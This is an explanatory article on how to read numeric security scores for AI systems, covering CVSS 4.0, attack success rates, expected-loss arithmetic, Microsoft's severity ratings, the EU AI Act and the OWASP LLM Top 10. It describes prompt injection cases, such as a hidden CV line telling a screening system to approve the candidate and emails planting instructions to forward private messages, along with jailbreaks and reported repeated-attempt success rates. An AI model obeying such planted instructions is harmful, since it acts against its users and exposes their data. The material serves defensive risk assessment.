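# How to read numeric security scores for AI systems: system, intended use and consequences

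## What the numbers are and what they are attached to

A security score for an AI system is any number meant to summarize how secure or vulnerable the system is. AI developers publish them when they release a model, security firms publish them in leaderboards, and teams that repair software use them to decide what to fix first. The number may be a severity rating from 0 to 10, the percentage of attacks that succeeded in a test, an estimate of what an attack would cost, or a place in a ranking. A 7 on a severity scale and a 7% attack success rate measure different things, and neither is the probability that a particular company will lose money next year. The terms for distinguishing these measures come mostly from ordinary computer security, where the examples are easier to picture.

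### One ordinary flaw

Many websites keep their records in a database and send it commands in a language called SQL. On a badly built site, a visitor can type a command into a search box and the database will run it. This is called SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that the problem is nearly 30 years old and that a single innocent-looking field can let an attacker copy or alter an entire database.

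Suppose a bakery's website has this flaw. The flaw is a vulnerability, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit. It exists even if no one finds it. An attack is an attempt to exploit it. An incident is an event that harms the system or its data, or puts them in danger. NIST's glossary entry for *security incident* includes occurrences that only potentially jeopardize information, so the bakery can have an incident without losing any records.

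Severity is how bad a weakness is if someone exploits it, judged on stated technical criteria, such as whether an outsider can read or change the database, and whether they need a password to do so. Consequence is the loss or harm to a particular owner. Suppose a bakery's database holds cake orders, and a clinic that runs the same software holds patient records. The flaw is equally severe in both places, but a break-in at the clinic does far more damage.

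Likelihood is the chance of harm over some stated period. NIST builds it from two estimates, the chance that someone tries and the chance that the attempt does damage, and for deliberate attacks it considers what attackers want, what they are capable of and whom they target. Risk takes likelihood and consequence together. Say that the bakery and the clinic each face a 5% chance of a break-in this year, which would cost the bakery $2,000 and the clinic $2 million. Multiplying gives expected losses of $100 and $100,000. (Multiplication is only the simplest way to combine the two. NIST prescribes no formula, and it cautions that risk assessments are often "not precise instruments of measurement".)

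In practice people mix these terms up, especially severity. The software company Red Hat rates the severity of flaws in its AI models on a four-point scale from Low to Critical, based on a technical analysis of the flaw rather than the current threat level. If someone publishes a working attack, an incident becomes much more likely, but the rating doesn't change. NIST uses the word more loosely. It ties severity to the harm that could follow and calls it "context-dependent", which makes it close in meaning to consequence. Anyone comparing two severity ratings therefore has to check which meaning the raters used.

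### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A large language model is a network trained to continue text, and systems built on one have two weaknesses that older software does not.

Prompt injection is the planting of instructions in material that an AI system reads, so that the system acts against the wishes of its user or operator. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a system to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the system to approve him. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, a similar attack on databases, by making the database treat whatever a visitor types as data and never as a command. A language model doesn't separate data from commands in this way, because it takes in everything as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. David C concludes that developers may never eliminate prompt injection and should plan to limit the damage. Some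 prompt injections usually still work after a fix, which is probably one reason testers report a rate rather than whether the flaw has been fixed.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should block. The attacker is the user. The developer Anthropic lists several safeguards against jailbreaks: classifiers (programs that detect and block harmful requests), controls on who gets access, safety training of the model, and monitoring after the fact.

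Prompt injection usually harms the system's own user or operator, or people whose data the system holds. In a jailbreak, the user gets what he asked for and outsiders are harmed, such as the owners of a network he then breaks into with the model's help.

Usage of "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" is not settled. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* calls prompt injection "direct" when users type the malicious text themselves to override the guardrails, which comes very close to a jailbreak. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks, as the OECD summarizes it, lists direct and indirect prompt injection separately from misuse. Companies also differ in what they rate. Red Hat does not count the production of harmful content as a security vulnerability, and Microsoft's current severity table for AI systems sorts content problems into "in scope" and "out of scope" without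 giving them a severity. The absence of a severe rating is therefore not evidence that a system resists jailbreaks, since the raters may not have assessed them.

### Four kinds of score

| Kind of score | What it counts | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity rating | How bad a weakness is if someone exploits it, on a fixed scale | A single weakness |
| Attack success rate | The share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved in a test | A whole system, facing one set of attacks |
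| Attacker cost or effort | The money, time, skill or number of tries that an attack takes | One weakness, or the cheapest known way into a whole system |
| Composite grade or rank | Several results rolled into one figure, or a system's place among its rivals | A whole system |

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the usual severity scale for software flaws. Under its current version, NIST's public database of flaws labels scores of 9.0 and above "Critical". Each CVSS score rates one flaw, not the whole product. A product with one flaw rated 9.8 may be more secure than a product with forty flaws rated 6, and no severity rating will show this.

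Attack success rates have the opposite limitation. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the rate as the fraction of attacks that a judge (a person, a simple rule or another model) counted as successful. The rate applies to the system as tested, but it does not show which weakness let the attacks through or how much harm any of them could do outside the laboratory.

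Effort and success rate are often two ways to report the same test. The news site VentureBeat described results that Anthropic published in February 2026 for its model Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, a single prompt injection attempt worked 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%. The same system is much weaker against an attacker who can make 200 attempts than against one who can make only one.

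Ranks are easy to read but hard to interpret. *FrontierBreach*, a leaderboard from the security vendor PromptArmor, compares models by how often attacks succeed against them in business tasks such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark on which attacks succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model has a perfect record on every other known benchmark but not on this one, so its rank depends on which leaderboard the reader consults.

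### Model, system, deployment

A security score applies to a model, a system or a deployment, though headlines tend to call all three "the AI". The model is the trained network. The system is the product someone builds around the model, including its instructions, tools, filters and permissions. The deployment is that product in use by particular people for a particular purpose.

One model can be part of several systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of a single model. Fable was for general use and had extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the next pair also differs only in its safeguards, which are more permissive on Mythos. In the fields those safeguards cover, a jailbreak rate measured on Fable would mislead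 anyone who applied it to Mythos, even though the underlying network is identical.

Filters change the number for prompt injection too. When Anthropic updated its Claude browser extension, it published attack success rates for four models, each tested alone, with the old safeguards and with the improved ones. In the Opus 4.6 results, safeguards reduced the rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. The model's environment mattered still more. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model in a constrained coding environment, even without safeguards.

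Newer models do much better, but their scores still depend on the setting. The Decoder, another news site, reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, while in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers reached a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. Each figure accurately describes Opus 5 in a particular system. Even a bare model in a laboratory has settings. Chouldechova and colleagues write the response to a prompt *P* as *L(P; φ)*, where *φ* is the configuration, including the operator's standing instructions and the degree of randomness in the output. If *φ* changes, the rate measured before may no longer apply.

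Deploying a system changes the software less than it changes what is at stake. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection that does little in a tightly confined agent could leak data or make unauthorized changes if the agent has broad access to files and stored passwords. Users grant many of those permissions themselves after testing ends.

The significance of even a modest leak can change in this way. In a June 2026 list of the ways AI agents fail, Microsoft described the exposure of a chatbot's hidden instructions as mostly a reputational problem, but considered the same exposure more serious in an agent because it shows an attacker the tools and approval rules they have to get past. Microsoft's severity table, however, does not count extracting those instructions as a vulnerability. The two positions are compatible if the table rates the leak alone and the list covers what the leak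 makes possible next, which a reader who saw only the table would miss.

### One model, three jobs

Consider a single language model in three deployments.

The first is a drafting tool. Marketing staff give it a brief and background documents, it returns advertising copy, and an employee reads the copy before publication. It has no access to customer records and cannot send anything. If a background document contains a planted instruction, the tool produces a strange draft, which the employee deletes. The worst plausible case is that a tired employee approves a false claim about a competitor. Under Microsoft's table, an injection that can only influence the output gets no severity rating. Microsoft's 2023 *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* had already excluded cases where only the attacker sees the manipulated answer.

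The email assistant reads a person's inbox and sends replies. It therefore has what the Frontier Model Forum, following practitioners, calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to content from strangers, and a means of sending information out. A stranger's email could carry hidden instructions to collect sensitive messages and forward them. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistants. Researchers at the security firm Varonis found that attackers could use a specially made link to extract users' data. Microsoft patched the flaw in August 2026. In Microsoft's table, theft of another user's data is Critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and Important if the victim has to click.

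The payment agent reads invoices and pays them from a company's account. David C's rule of thumb for any system with tools is to assume the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to those tools. The drafting tool has no access to other tools, so its worst case is minor. The worst case for the payment agent is losing as much money as the account and its limits allow, possibly before anyone notices. Requiring a person to approve each payment would help, and might lower the rating from Critical to Important under Microsoft's criteria. However, the Frontier Model Forum warns that some people click through such approvals without reading them.

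This ordering applies to prompt injection but not to jailbreaks. A jailbreak draws on the information the model can produce, and all three systems use the same model. If the drafting tool is open to the public and the payment agent serves only six accountants, someone who wants dangerous instructions is more likely to go through the drafting tool, even though it looks harmless.

Suppose a vendor quotes a buyer the same score, such as the 2.0% Opus 5 received in Gray Swan's test, for each of these three products. The buyer has three questions to ask.

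- Of what system? The figure comes from a general test with 15 attempts per attack, and the vendor's product has its own tools, filters and settings, which may make it stronger or weaker than the version in the test.
- For what use? A drafting tool that reads only the company's own documents gives strangers few chances to plant anything, whereas an email assistant takes in text from strangers all day.
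- With what result if it fails? One success could mean a discarded draft, a leaked inbox or an emptied account, and the 2.0% is the same in each case.

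## Why the same score means different things in different uses

Anyone choosing whether to buy the drafting tool, the email assistant or the payment agent wants to know how much harm to expect from it. An attack success rate bears on that question but doesn't answer it. The argument has four premises:

1. A security score describes a system or a flaw under the conditions of a test or a rating scheme.
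2. A decision to deploy a system, or to pay for protecting it, needs an estimate of the harm to expect in that deployment.
3. That harm depends on who attacks and how often, on what the system can do once an attack works, and on what there is to lose.
4. Two deployments can differ in all of these respects and still carry the same score.

So the score alone cannot settle the decision.

A flaw can have a high severity score without being attacked often. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, covers a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an outsider obtain information over a network. The entry gives the weakness a severity score of 9.3, which is Critical, but lists exploitation as "none" and marks the attack as one that cannot be automated.

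Scores can still be compared within the same use. A company choosing between two payment agents for the same account faces much the same attackers and potential losses with either, so the agent with the lower attack success rate is probably the safer choice, provided the test resembled the attacks the company will face. A true attack success rate of zero would also mean the same thing in every use, but tests can't establish one. A system that fails against one in every thousand attacks would still withstand 129 independent attempts about 88% of the time. David C warned that a rate of zero may not be achievable for prompt injection.

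### Working out the expected loss

To put the premises into numbers, the sum worked for the bakery and the clinic needs one more factor, the number of attempts:

expected yearly loss = N × p × L

N is the number of hostile attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and L is the average loss per success. The EU's AI Act defines risk similarly. *Article 3*, the definitions page in the European Commission's online edition of the law, describes risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, though it does not prescribe multiplying them.

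The figures below are invented.

| | Drafting tool | Payment agent | Payment agent with human approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile attempts a year (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance of success (p) | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected successes a year | 200 | 10 | 1 |
| Loss per success (L) | $50 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $10,000 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |

Attackers fool the drafting tool 200 times a year, and each time an employee wastes $50 worth of time on a strange draft. They fool the payment agent only ten times a year, but each time the account loses $200,000. The payment agent's success rate for attacks is 20 times lower, but its loss per success is 4,000 times higher, so its expected loss is 200 times higher despite its better score.

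The last column shows the effect of adding a person who approves each payment and stops 90% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The expected loss is still 20 times the drafting tool's. The approver would have to stop 99.5% of those attacks to make the two losses equal. A $1,000 limit on each payment would make them equal instead, if every successful attack yields a single payment. The attack success rate would still be 1%, so a buyer who looked only at that score would see no improvement.

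The cost of approval can also be compared with the expected loss. Suppose the agent pays 50,000 invoices a year and a clerk paid $40 an hour spends two minutes checking each one. Approval then costs about $67,000 and saves $1.8 million. A second reader for 50,000 advertising drafts would cost the same but could save at most $10,000. The extra check is therefore worth paying for with the invoice agent but not with the advertising system, even though the invoice agent has the better score.

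Subtracting 90% for the approval step counts that step twice if testers measured the 1% success rate with it already in place. The reduction in loss also depends on which attacks the approver catches. Suppose nine of the year's ten thefts take $20,000 each and one takes $1.82 million, which still averages $200,000. An approver who catches only the nine small thefts stops 90% of the thefts but prevents only 9% of the loss.

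The formula also leaves out what the system earns or saves, which restrictions can reduce. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, argued to the software security vendor ReversingLabs that restricting an agent makes it both less capable and less secure, because it can no longer find and close its own security gaps. That may be true of an agent that maintains software, but it is hard to see how it applies to a cap on invoice payments.

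### Cases that strain the formula

Many small losses and a rare, enormous loss can have the same average. Suppose a company with $50 million in assets has two agents. The first loses $200,000 to theft ten times a year. Attackers try the second once a year, with a one in a thousand chance of success, but a success would cost $2 billion. Both agents have an expected yearly loss of $2 million. The company can budget for the thefts, but the $2 billion loss would put it out of business, with no chance to recover in later years. Anyone facing losses of this kind also needs to know the chance of a loss they could not survive, and may reasonably turn down a deployment for that reason alone.

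Some practical advice already treats irreversible harm separately. *The hardest AI security problems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security executive Steve Wilson recommends human approval for anything hard to reverse. That rule depends on the type of action and needs no estimate of N or p.

The bankrupt company also shows how a loss can fall on other people. It can pay only the first $50 million, so its own expected loss from the second agent is $50,000 a year. The remaining $1.95 million a year in expected losses falls on customers, creditors and anyone else the attack hurts. The formula includes these losses only if the person who fills in L counts them. A jailbreak is the extreme case because the operator may lose nothing.

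Some harms have no agreed price. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths and serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Any dollar figure for most of these would be arbitrary. One option is to leave out L and multiply only N by p. If an agent that ranks patients for treatment faces 1,000 attempts a year with a 1% success rate, attackers will corrupt about ten rankings a year. A hospital can decide that ten is too many without pricing them. It still has no common unit for comparing those ten rankings with, say, $2 million of invoice fraud, so somebody has to make that judgment openly.

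The formula is easiest to misuse when attackers respond to the value of the target, because N then depends on L. Suppose an attempt on the payment agent costs a thief $300. Without human approval, an attempt brings in 1% of $200,000 on average, or $2,000. With approval it brings in $200, so the thief loses money. Rational thieves would go elsewhere, which would reduce N, and the approval step would therefore cut losses by more than 90%. Conversely, if the company doubles the agent's payment limit, and both the typical theft and the number of attempts double as a result, the expected loss rises fourfold, to $8 million. The success rate may also rise, since a larger prize justifies more skill and more tries. A company that raises the limit but uses last year's N will get an estimate that is much too low.

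Not every attacker calculates this way. Some want publicity or revenge, and automated attacks hit any system they can reach. The thief's gain can also differ greatly from the victim's loss. Stolen patient records, for example, might sell for very little but cost the clinic a lot of money.

### Microsoft's severity ratings

Microsoft's severity scale for AI flaws takes some account of how people use a system. When Microsoft introduced the scale in 2023, it explained that the severity of a manipulated response depends on how the product uses that response, with higher ratings if other users see it or if it feeds into decisions that affect them. Microsoft applied the same reasoning to poisoning, which means tampering with a model or its training data before release, so the same hidden backdoor could get different ratings in two products. The current table no longer has a category for poisoning.

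Microsoft's table still ties severity to the sensitivity of what an attacker obtains. A flaw that lets someone build a working copy of a model just by querying it is Critical when the model is confidential, Important when Microsoft classes it as "General", and Low when it is public. A flaw that lets someone reconstruct individual training records is Important, Moderate or Low on the same principle. The attacker's technique may be the same in every case, so these grades are a rough stand-in for L.

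For prompt injection, the rating is a rougher stand-in for consequences, because Microsoft's choice between Critical and Important depends on whether the victim has to click, not on what data are exposed. A flaw that exposes somebody's lunch plans and one that exposes a planned merger are both Critical if neither needs a click. Microsoft describes its rating table as guidelines and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so its staff may distinguish the two in practice. But Microsoft rates flaws for all its customers and cannot know what each of them keeps in their inbox. CVSS addresses this with optional environmental metrics, which a system's owner can use to adjust a score to local conditions.

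### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's legal standard depends partly on how a system is used. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers uses outside that purpose that may result from ordinary human behavior or interaction with other systems. An unplanned change made after a system goes on the market counts as a "substantial modification" if it alters the purpose for which the provider had the system assessed. An assessment under the Act is therefore tied to a particular purpose, while most published security scores are not.

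The main security rule, the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and maintain it throughout their life. Robustness here means withstanding errors, faults and inconsistencies, and cybersecurity means withstanding outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does. Article 15 directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it sets no pass mark. Security measures must suit "the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a 1% attack success rate could be adequate for one high-risk system and inadequate for another.

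Because of this flexibility, a provider cannot tell from a test result alone whether it has complied. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in Article 15 and in the corresponding rules for general-purpose models.

"High-risk" in the Act also doesn't mean high expected loss. According to the National Law Review, high-risk stand-alone systems include those for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A system that scores job applications would probably fall under Article 15, but the invoice-paying agent probably would not, even though it could lose a lot of money.

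None of these duties applies yet, because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a Slovenian guide to the changes, they will apply from 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and machinery.

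The Omnibus added another way to comply. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a high-risk system that falls under the Cyber Resilience Act and satisfies certain conditions in it counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Act is the EU's law on the security of digital products, and as Constantin points out, it governs products, not how companies deploy an agent. After a provider complies this way, a customer could give the product much wider permissions than anyone had assessed.

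### Objections

Suppliers of general-purpose models can fairly complain that they don't know what their customers will do with them. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* argues that the AI Act's term "intended purpose", which comes from product safety law, fits badly with ChatGPT or Copilot because they can carry out all sorts of tasks. No supplier could estimate L for all of these tasks.

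A supplier doesn't need to know every use of its system. It can report success rates together with the test conditions, and the deployer, who knows the account limits and the data, can estimate N and L. The amended AI Act divides some of the work this way. When another company turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that its system is not to be made high-risk, but the customer then has less information where the stakes are higher. Suppliers also know some of the uses. One that advertises its assistant for paying invoices knows about at least that use, and under the Act its advertising helps to define the system's intended purpose.

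Letting the deployer estimate L creates a different problem, because deployers have reasons to understate it. A low estimate means fewer safeguards to pay for, and other people may bear much of the loss anyway. Even an honest deployer can overlook a possible loss. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off hundreds of operations, so an attack may run up a large computing bill without stealing anything. The best protection is probably to base L on facts that an outsider can check, such as which accounts the agent can reach, how much it may spend and how many records it can open. These facts give an upper bound that doesn't depend on the deployer's good faith. Keeping a fixed severity rating alongside the estimate also helps, because a deployer can't lower that rating by being optimistic about its own business.

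The most common complaint about such estimates is that they are all guesses, and often they are. Suppose a company knows only that its payment agent will face between 100 and 10,000 attempts a year, and that each successful one will cost between $20,000 and $2 million. At a 1% success rate, its expected annual loss is between $20,000 and $200 million, which is too wide a range to set a budget from.

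But the bottom of that range is still double the drafting tool's $10,000, so the company knows to protect the payment agent first. It can also use a threshold instead of a range. With 1,000 attempts on each system, the payment agent is worse whenever a successful attack on it costs more than $1,000, and a treasurer can say whether it does without forecasting anything. Comparing the two by success rate alone also involves a guess, because it assumes that a spoiled draft and a stolen payment cost the same. If the ranges for two systems overlap heavily, the formula can't rank them, and the company should say so. Many organizations fall back on a risk matrix, a grid of broad bands for likelihood and consequence, but this doesn't remove the uncertainty.

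### How little the incident records reveal

Better records of past attacks would narrow the range of these guesses. The largest recent attempt to use such records is the 2026 *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, which ranks the main risks of products built on large language models. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of common software risks, released it on August 4. Hundreds of experts contributed, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026). Earlier editions relied on expert judgment alone, but this one also used incident data.

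According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Using automated classifiers, it found that 6,639 had enough detail to sort. The project gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight in the ranking and the incident data one-quarter, because it feared that one noisy year of data could wrongly override the experts. Wilson, who founded the list, said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to use in the decision.

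The two sources disagreed most usefully over prompt injection. The experts ranked it first, but *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it would not have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to development teams fighting prompt injection hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article from another security vendor, goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defenses are working.

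The incident counts don't establish OWASP's conclusion that good defenses explain the low number of successful attacks. The number would also be low if there were few attackers, or if victims didn't notice or report attacks. The explanation matters to a company with no defenses, which should expect far more successful attacks than the record suggests if OWASP is right, but not if attackers are simply scarce. Telling these explanations apart would require the number of attempts, or at least a comparison between protected and unprotected systems, and incident reports contain neither.

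Because of the same gap, nobody can turn the 6,639 incidents into a rate. At best, the figure counts known successes, which corresponds to the sum of N × p over an unknown number of systems, and it doesn't include the loss for any of them. It may also include flaws that nobody is known to have exploited, because vulnerability databases list those too, such as the Copilot flaw rated 9.3.

Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other software act on, showed the opposite pattern. Invicti reports that it ranked near the bottom in the experts' judgment but near the top in the incident record. It finished seventh. Much of this harm needs no attacker, since an agent can pay the wrong invoice through its own mistake. N × p × L covers only hostile attempts, so a deployer has to estimate losses from ordinary errors separately, and attack success rates don't help with that estimate.

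"Excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third, with largely similar results from the vote and the incidents. OWASP uses the term for systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than their job requires, which can turn a bad output into a damaging action. Functions, permissions and autonomy are choices about the system and its deployment, and they affect L at least as much as p. A company can look them up in its own settings today, while its best evidence for N is probably its own log of attempted attacks.

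## What a CVSS score says and leaves out

Suppliers rarely know what permissions and limits each customer will give an AI agent. So under the CVSS severity scale, the supplier or a public body such as NIST rates a flaw for a bad but realistic case, and the customer adjusts that rating to its own circumstances. FIRST, a US non-profit organization that supports security incident teams, owns the scale and released the current version, 4.0, in November 2023.

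### The metrics

An assessor scores a flaw by choosing a value for each metric in a list. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the specification for version 4.0, sorts the metrics into four groups: base, threat, environmental and supplemental.

The eleven base metrics are required and cover properties of the flaw that don't change over time or between users. Five describe how hard the flaw is to exploit. The other six describe damage to confidentiality (only authorized people see the information), integrity (the information is trustworthy) and availability (the system keeps working). The assessor rates each kind of damage twice, once for the "vulnerable system", which contains the flaw, and once for "subsequent systems", meaning anything else the attack harms.

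OWASP gives an example in the documentation for AIVSS, its scoring system for AI agents. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an autonomous agent that runs a city's water treatment. The agent shuts off the water supply and starts an automated decontamination. The last column shows the values OWASP chose.

| Base metric | What it asks | Values, worst first | Water-treatment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
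| Attack Vector (AV) | How close must the attacker get? | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Adjacent: the laptop is on the local network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Must the attacker get past a security mechanism? | Low, High | Low |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Does success depend on conditions the attacker doesn't fully control? | None, Present | None |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access must the attacker already have? | None, Low, High | High: the agent trusts the laptop |
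| User Interaction (UI) | Must someone else do something? | None, Passive, Active | None |
| Confidentiality (VC) | How much does the vulnerable system lose? | High, Low, None | None: the malware stole no data |
| Integrity (VI) | Same question | High, Low, None | High: decontamination on false data |
| Availability (VA) | Same question | High, Low, None | High: the water supply stops |
| The same three for subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | How much do other systems lose? | High, Low, None | None for all three |

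The vector string lists these choices as abbreviations in a fixed order. OWASP's string begins `CVSS:4.0/AV:A/AC:L/AT:N`, which gives the version and the first three rows of the table, and the remaining rows follow. Anyone with the full string can recalculate the score and see which choice they disagree with. FIRST requires publishers to give both the score and the string.

The threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity. Its values are Attacked, Proof-of-Concept (someone has published working attack code, but nobody has reported an attack) and Unreported. If the assessor leaves it blank, the calculation assumes Attacked, so filling it in cannot raise the score.

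The customer sets the values in the environmental group. It can replace any base value with one that fits its own network, and state how much it needs confidentiality, integrity and availability. For subsequent systems, the group also includes a value above High, called Safety, which applies when an attack could predictably cause major injuries or worse.

The supplemental metrics never change the score. One records whether attackers can automate the attack. Another, Value Density, distinguishes a flaw in one person's email program from a flaw in a central mail server. This distinction is important for AI assistants that read email.

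### Bands, labels and risk

FIRST divides the scale into None (0), Low (0.1 to 3.9), Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) and Critical (9.0 to 10.0). A score of 7.5 could be based on any of four combinations of metrics, and a label shows which ones the assessor filled in. CVSS-B uses the base metrics alone, CVSS-BT adds threat metrics, CVSS-BE adds environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE uses all three.

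FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) states that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. FIRST considers a CVSS-BTE score "much closer" to risk. But the specification lists monetary losses, the number of customers affected and threats to life or property among the factors outside the scope of CVSS, although the Safety value partly covers threats to life. So even a CVSS-BTE score can't replace the estimate of L in the expected-loss formula.

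### How the water-treatment agent gets a 6.9

OWASP's values give a base score of 6.9, which is Medium, even though a city loses its water. This is because of how FIRST converts metrics into numbers.

Version 4.0 allows about 15 million combinations of base, threat and environmental values. FIRST's committee sorted them into 270 sets of roughly similar severity and asked experts to compare the sets with one another. It turned the comparisons into a ranking with Elo, the method that ranks chess players by their game results. Five of the committee's more than 30 members then marked where they thought Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the committee averaged their answers. Finally, it fitted the ranked sets into the scores available in each band.

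To score a vector, an assessor looks up the score for its set, then subtracts a little if the vector isn't among the most severe in that set. Debian's *constants4.py*, part of a free CVSS calculator, lists the set scores. The water-treatment vector's set has a score of 7.2.

The amount to subtract is calculated for each group, then averaged. In the group for attacker access, the vector is two steps below the worst case, out of a possible four, because the attacker needs High privileges. The next set down in that group scores 5.3, which is 1.9 below 7.2, and half of 1.9 is 0.95. In the group for damage to the vulnerable system, the vector is one step below the worst case, out of a possible eight, because the malware stole no data. The gap there is 1.5, and an eighth of it is about 0.19. Two more groups subtract nothing, and the group for subsequent systems is left out of the average because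 it is already at its lowest level. The mean of 0.95, 0.19, 0 and 0 is 0.28, and 7.2 minus 0.28 rounds to 6.9.

The score is as low as it is mostly because of the access the attacker needs. If anyone on the internet could do the same damage without logging in, the base score would be 8.8. The lower score makes sense as a measure of how exposed the flaw is, but it offers little reassurance to a utility that already has malware on its maintenance laptop.

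The other reason is that OWASP rated all the damage as damage to the vulnerable system. FIRST defines a system by its function and says that a component serving only one system is part of that system, as with a database that serves only a smart speaker. The pumps could reasonably count as part of the water-treatment system under that rule, but the hospitals, factories and homes that lose their water are harder to include. OWASP did use the subsequent-system metrics in another example, where a message passed on by one agent made other agents crash.

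The table shows what happens to the score when an assessor changes these choices, using FIRST's method and the same table of set scores.

| Change to the original vector | Label | Score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | CVSS-B | 6.9 | Medium |
| Integrity and availability of subsequent systems set to High | CVSS-B | 8.3 | High |
| Both set to Safety by the utility | CVSS-BE | 9.2 | Critical |
| Exploit Maturity set to Unreported | CVSS-BT | 4.5 | Medium |
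| Safety and Unreported together | CVSS-BTE | 7.3 | High |

Safety is only an environmental value, so a supplier can't include it in a base score. A supplier can flag a danger to people in the supplemental group, but the score stays at 6.9. The utility has to set the Safety value itself, and probably should here, since a city without water has trouble fighting fires and running hospitals. If the utility sets only the threat metric, to reflect that no one has reported such an attack, the score falls to 4.5 and the flaw moves further down the repair list.

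### Where AI systems fit badly

FIRST designed CVSS for flaws that an attacker can usually exploit repeatedly with the same result. Prompt injection often works only some of the time, and CVSS has no metric for success rate. FIRST states that the Attack Complexity metric does not depend on how many attempts an attack takes. The Attack Requirements metric is closer to accounting for success rate, because its Present value covers attacks that depend on timing and may need several launches. An assessor could treat a model's randomness the same way.

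If a stranger's message can make the email assistant reveal its owner's whole inbox every time, without the owner doing anything, the base score is 8.7. If the attack works only sometimes and the assessor sets Attack Requirements to Present, the score falls to 8.2, whether the attack works half the time or once in a thousand tries. A CVSS vector has no field for success rates such as Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6 after one attempt and after 200.

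Another assessor could set Attack Complexity to High instead, because the attacker has to get past the model's safety training. That also gives 8.2, as does choosing both. The same duplication occurs outside AI. In the worked examples in the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, by FIRST's CVSS committee, a flaw's score drops from 9.3 to 7.7 when the flaw is behind a firewall and an intrusion prevention system. Adding Attack Requirements leaves the score at 7.7.

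Jailbreaks fit CVSS even less well. If a chatbot explains how to make a poison, it has leaked no private data, its records are intact and it is still running. An assessor who takes the definitions literally will enter None for all six kinds of damage, which always gives a score of 0.0. The assessor could enter the Safety value instead, but FIRST describes it for flaws that affect the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, and a jailbreak arguably affects neither. For a public chatbot that needs no login, changing a single entry to Safety would raise the score from 0.0 to 8.9, so the score mostly reflects how the assessor reads the rules.

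A CVSS score also gives little information about whether anyone can fix a flaw. Earlier versions had a metric called Remediation Level, which recorded whether a patch or workaround existed, but FIRST retired it in version 4.0. The nearest replacement, Vulnerability Response Effort, is supplemental and measures the effort of the quickest available response. The change matters little for ordinary software, because a patch usually arrives and, according to the user guide, the old metric was usually set to the same value. But developers may never eliminate prompt injection, so a flaw that an update will close next week can have the same score as one that will last as long as the product. Customers who restrict the agent can lower their own scores through the environmental metrics.

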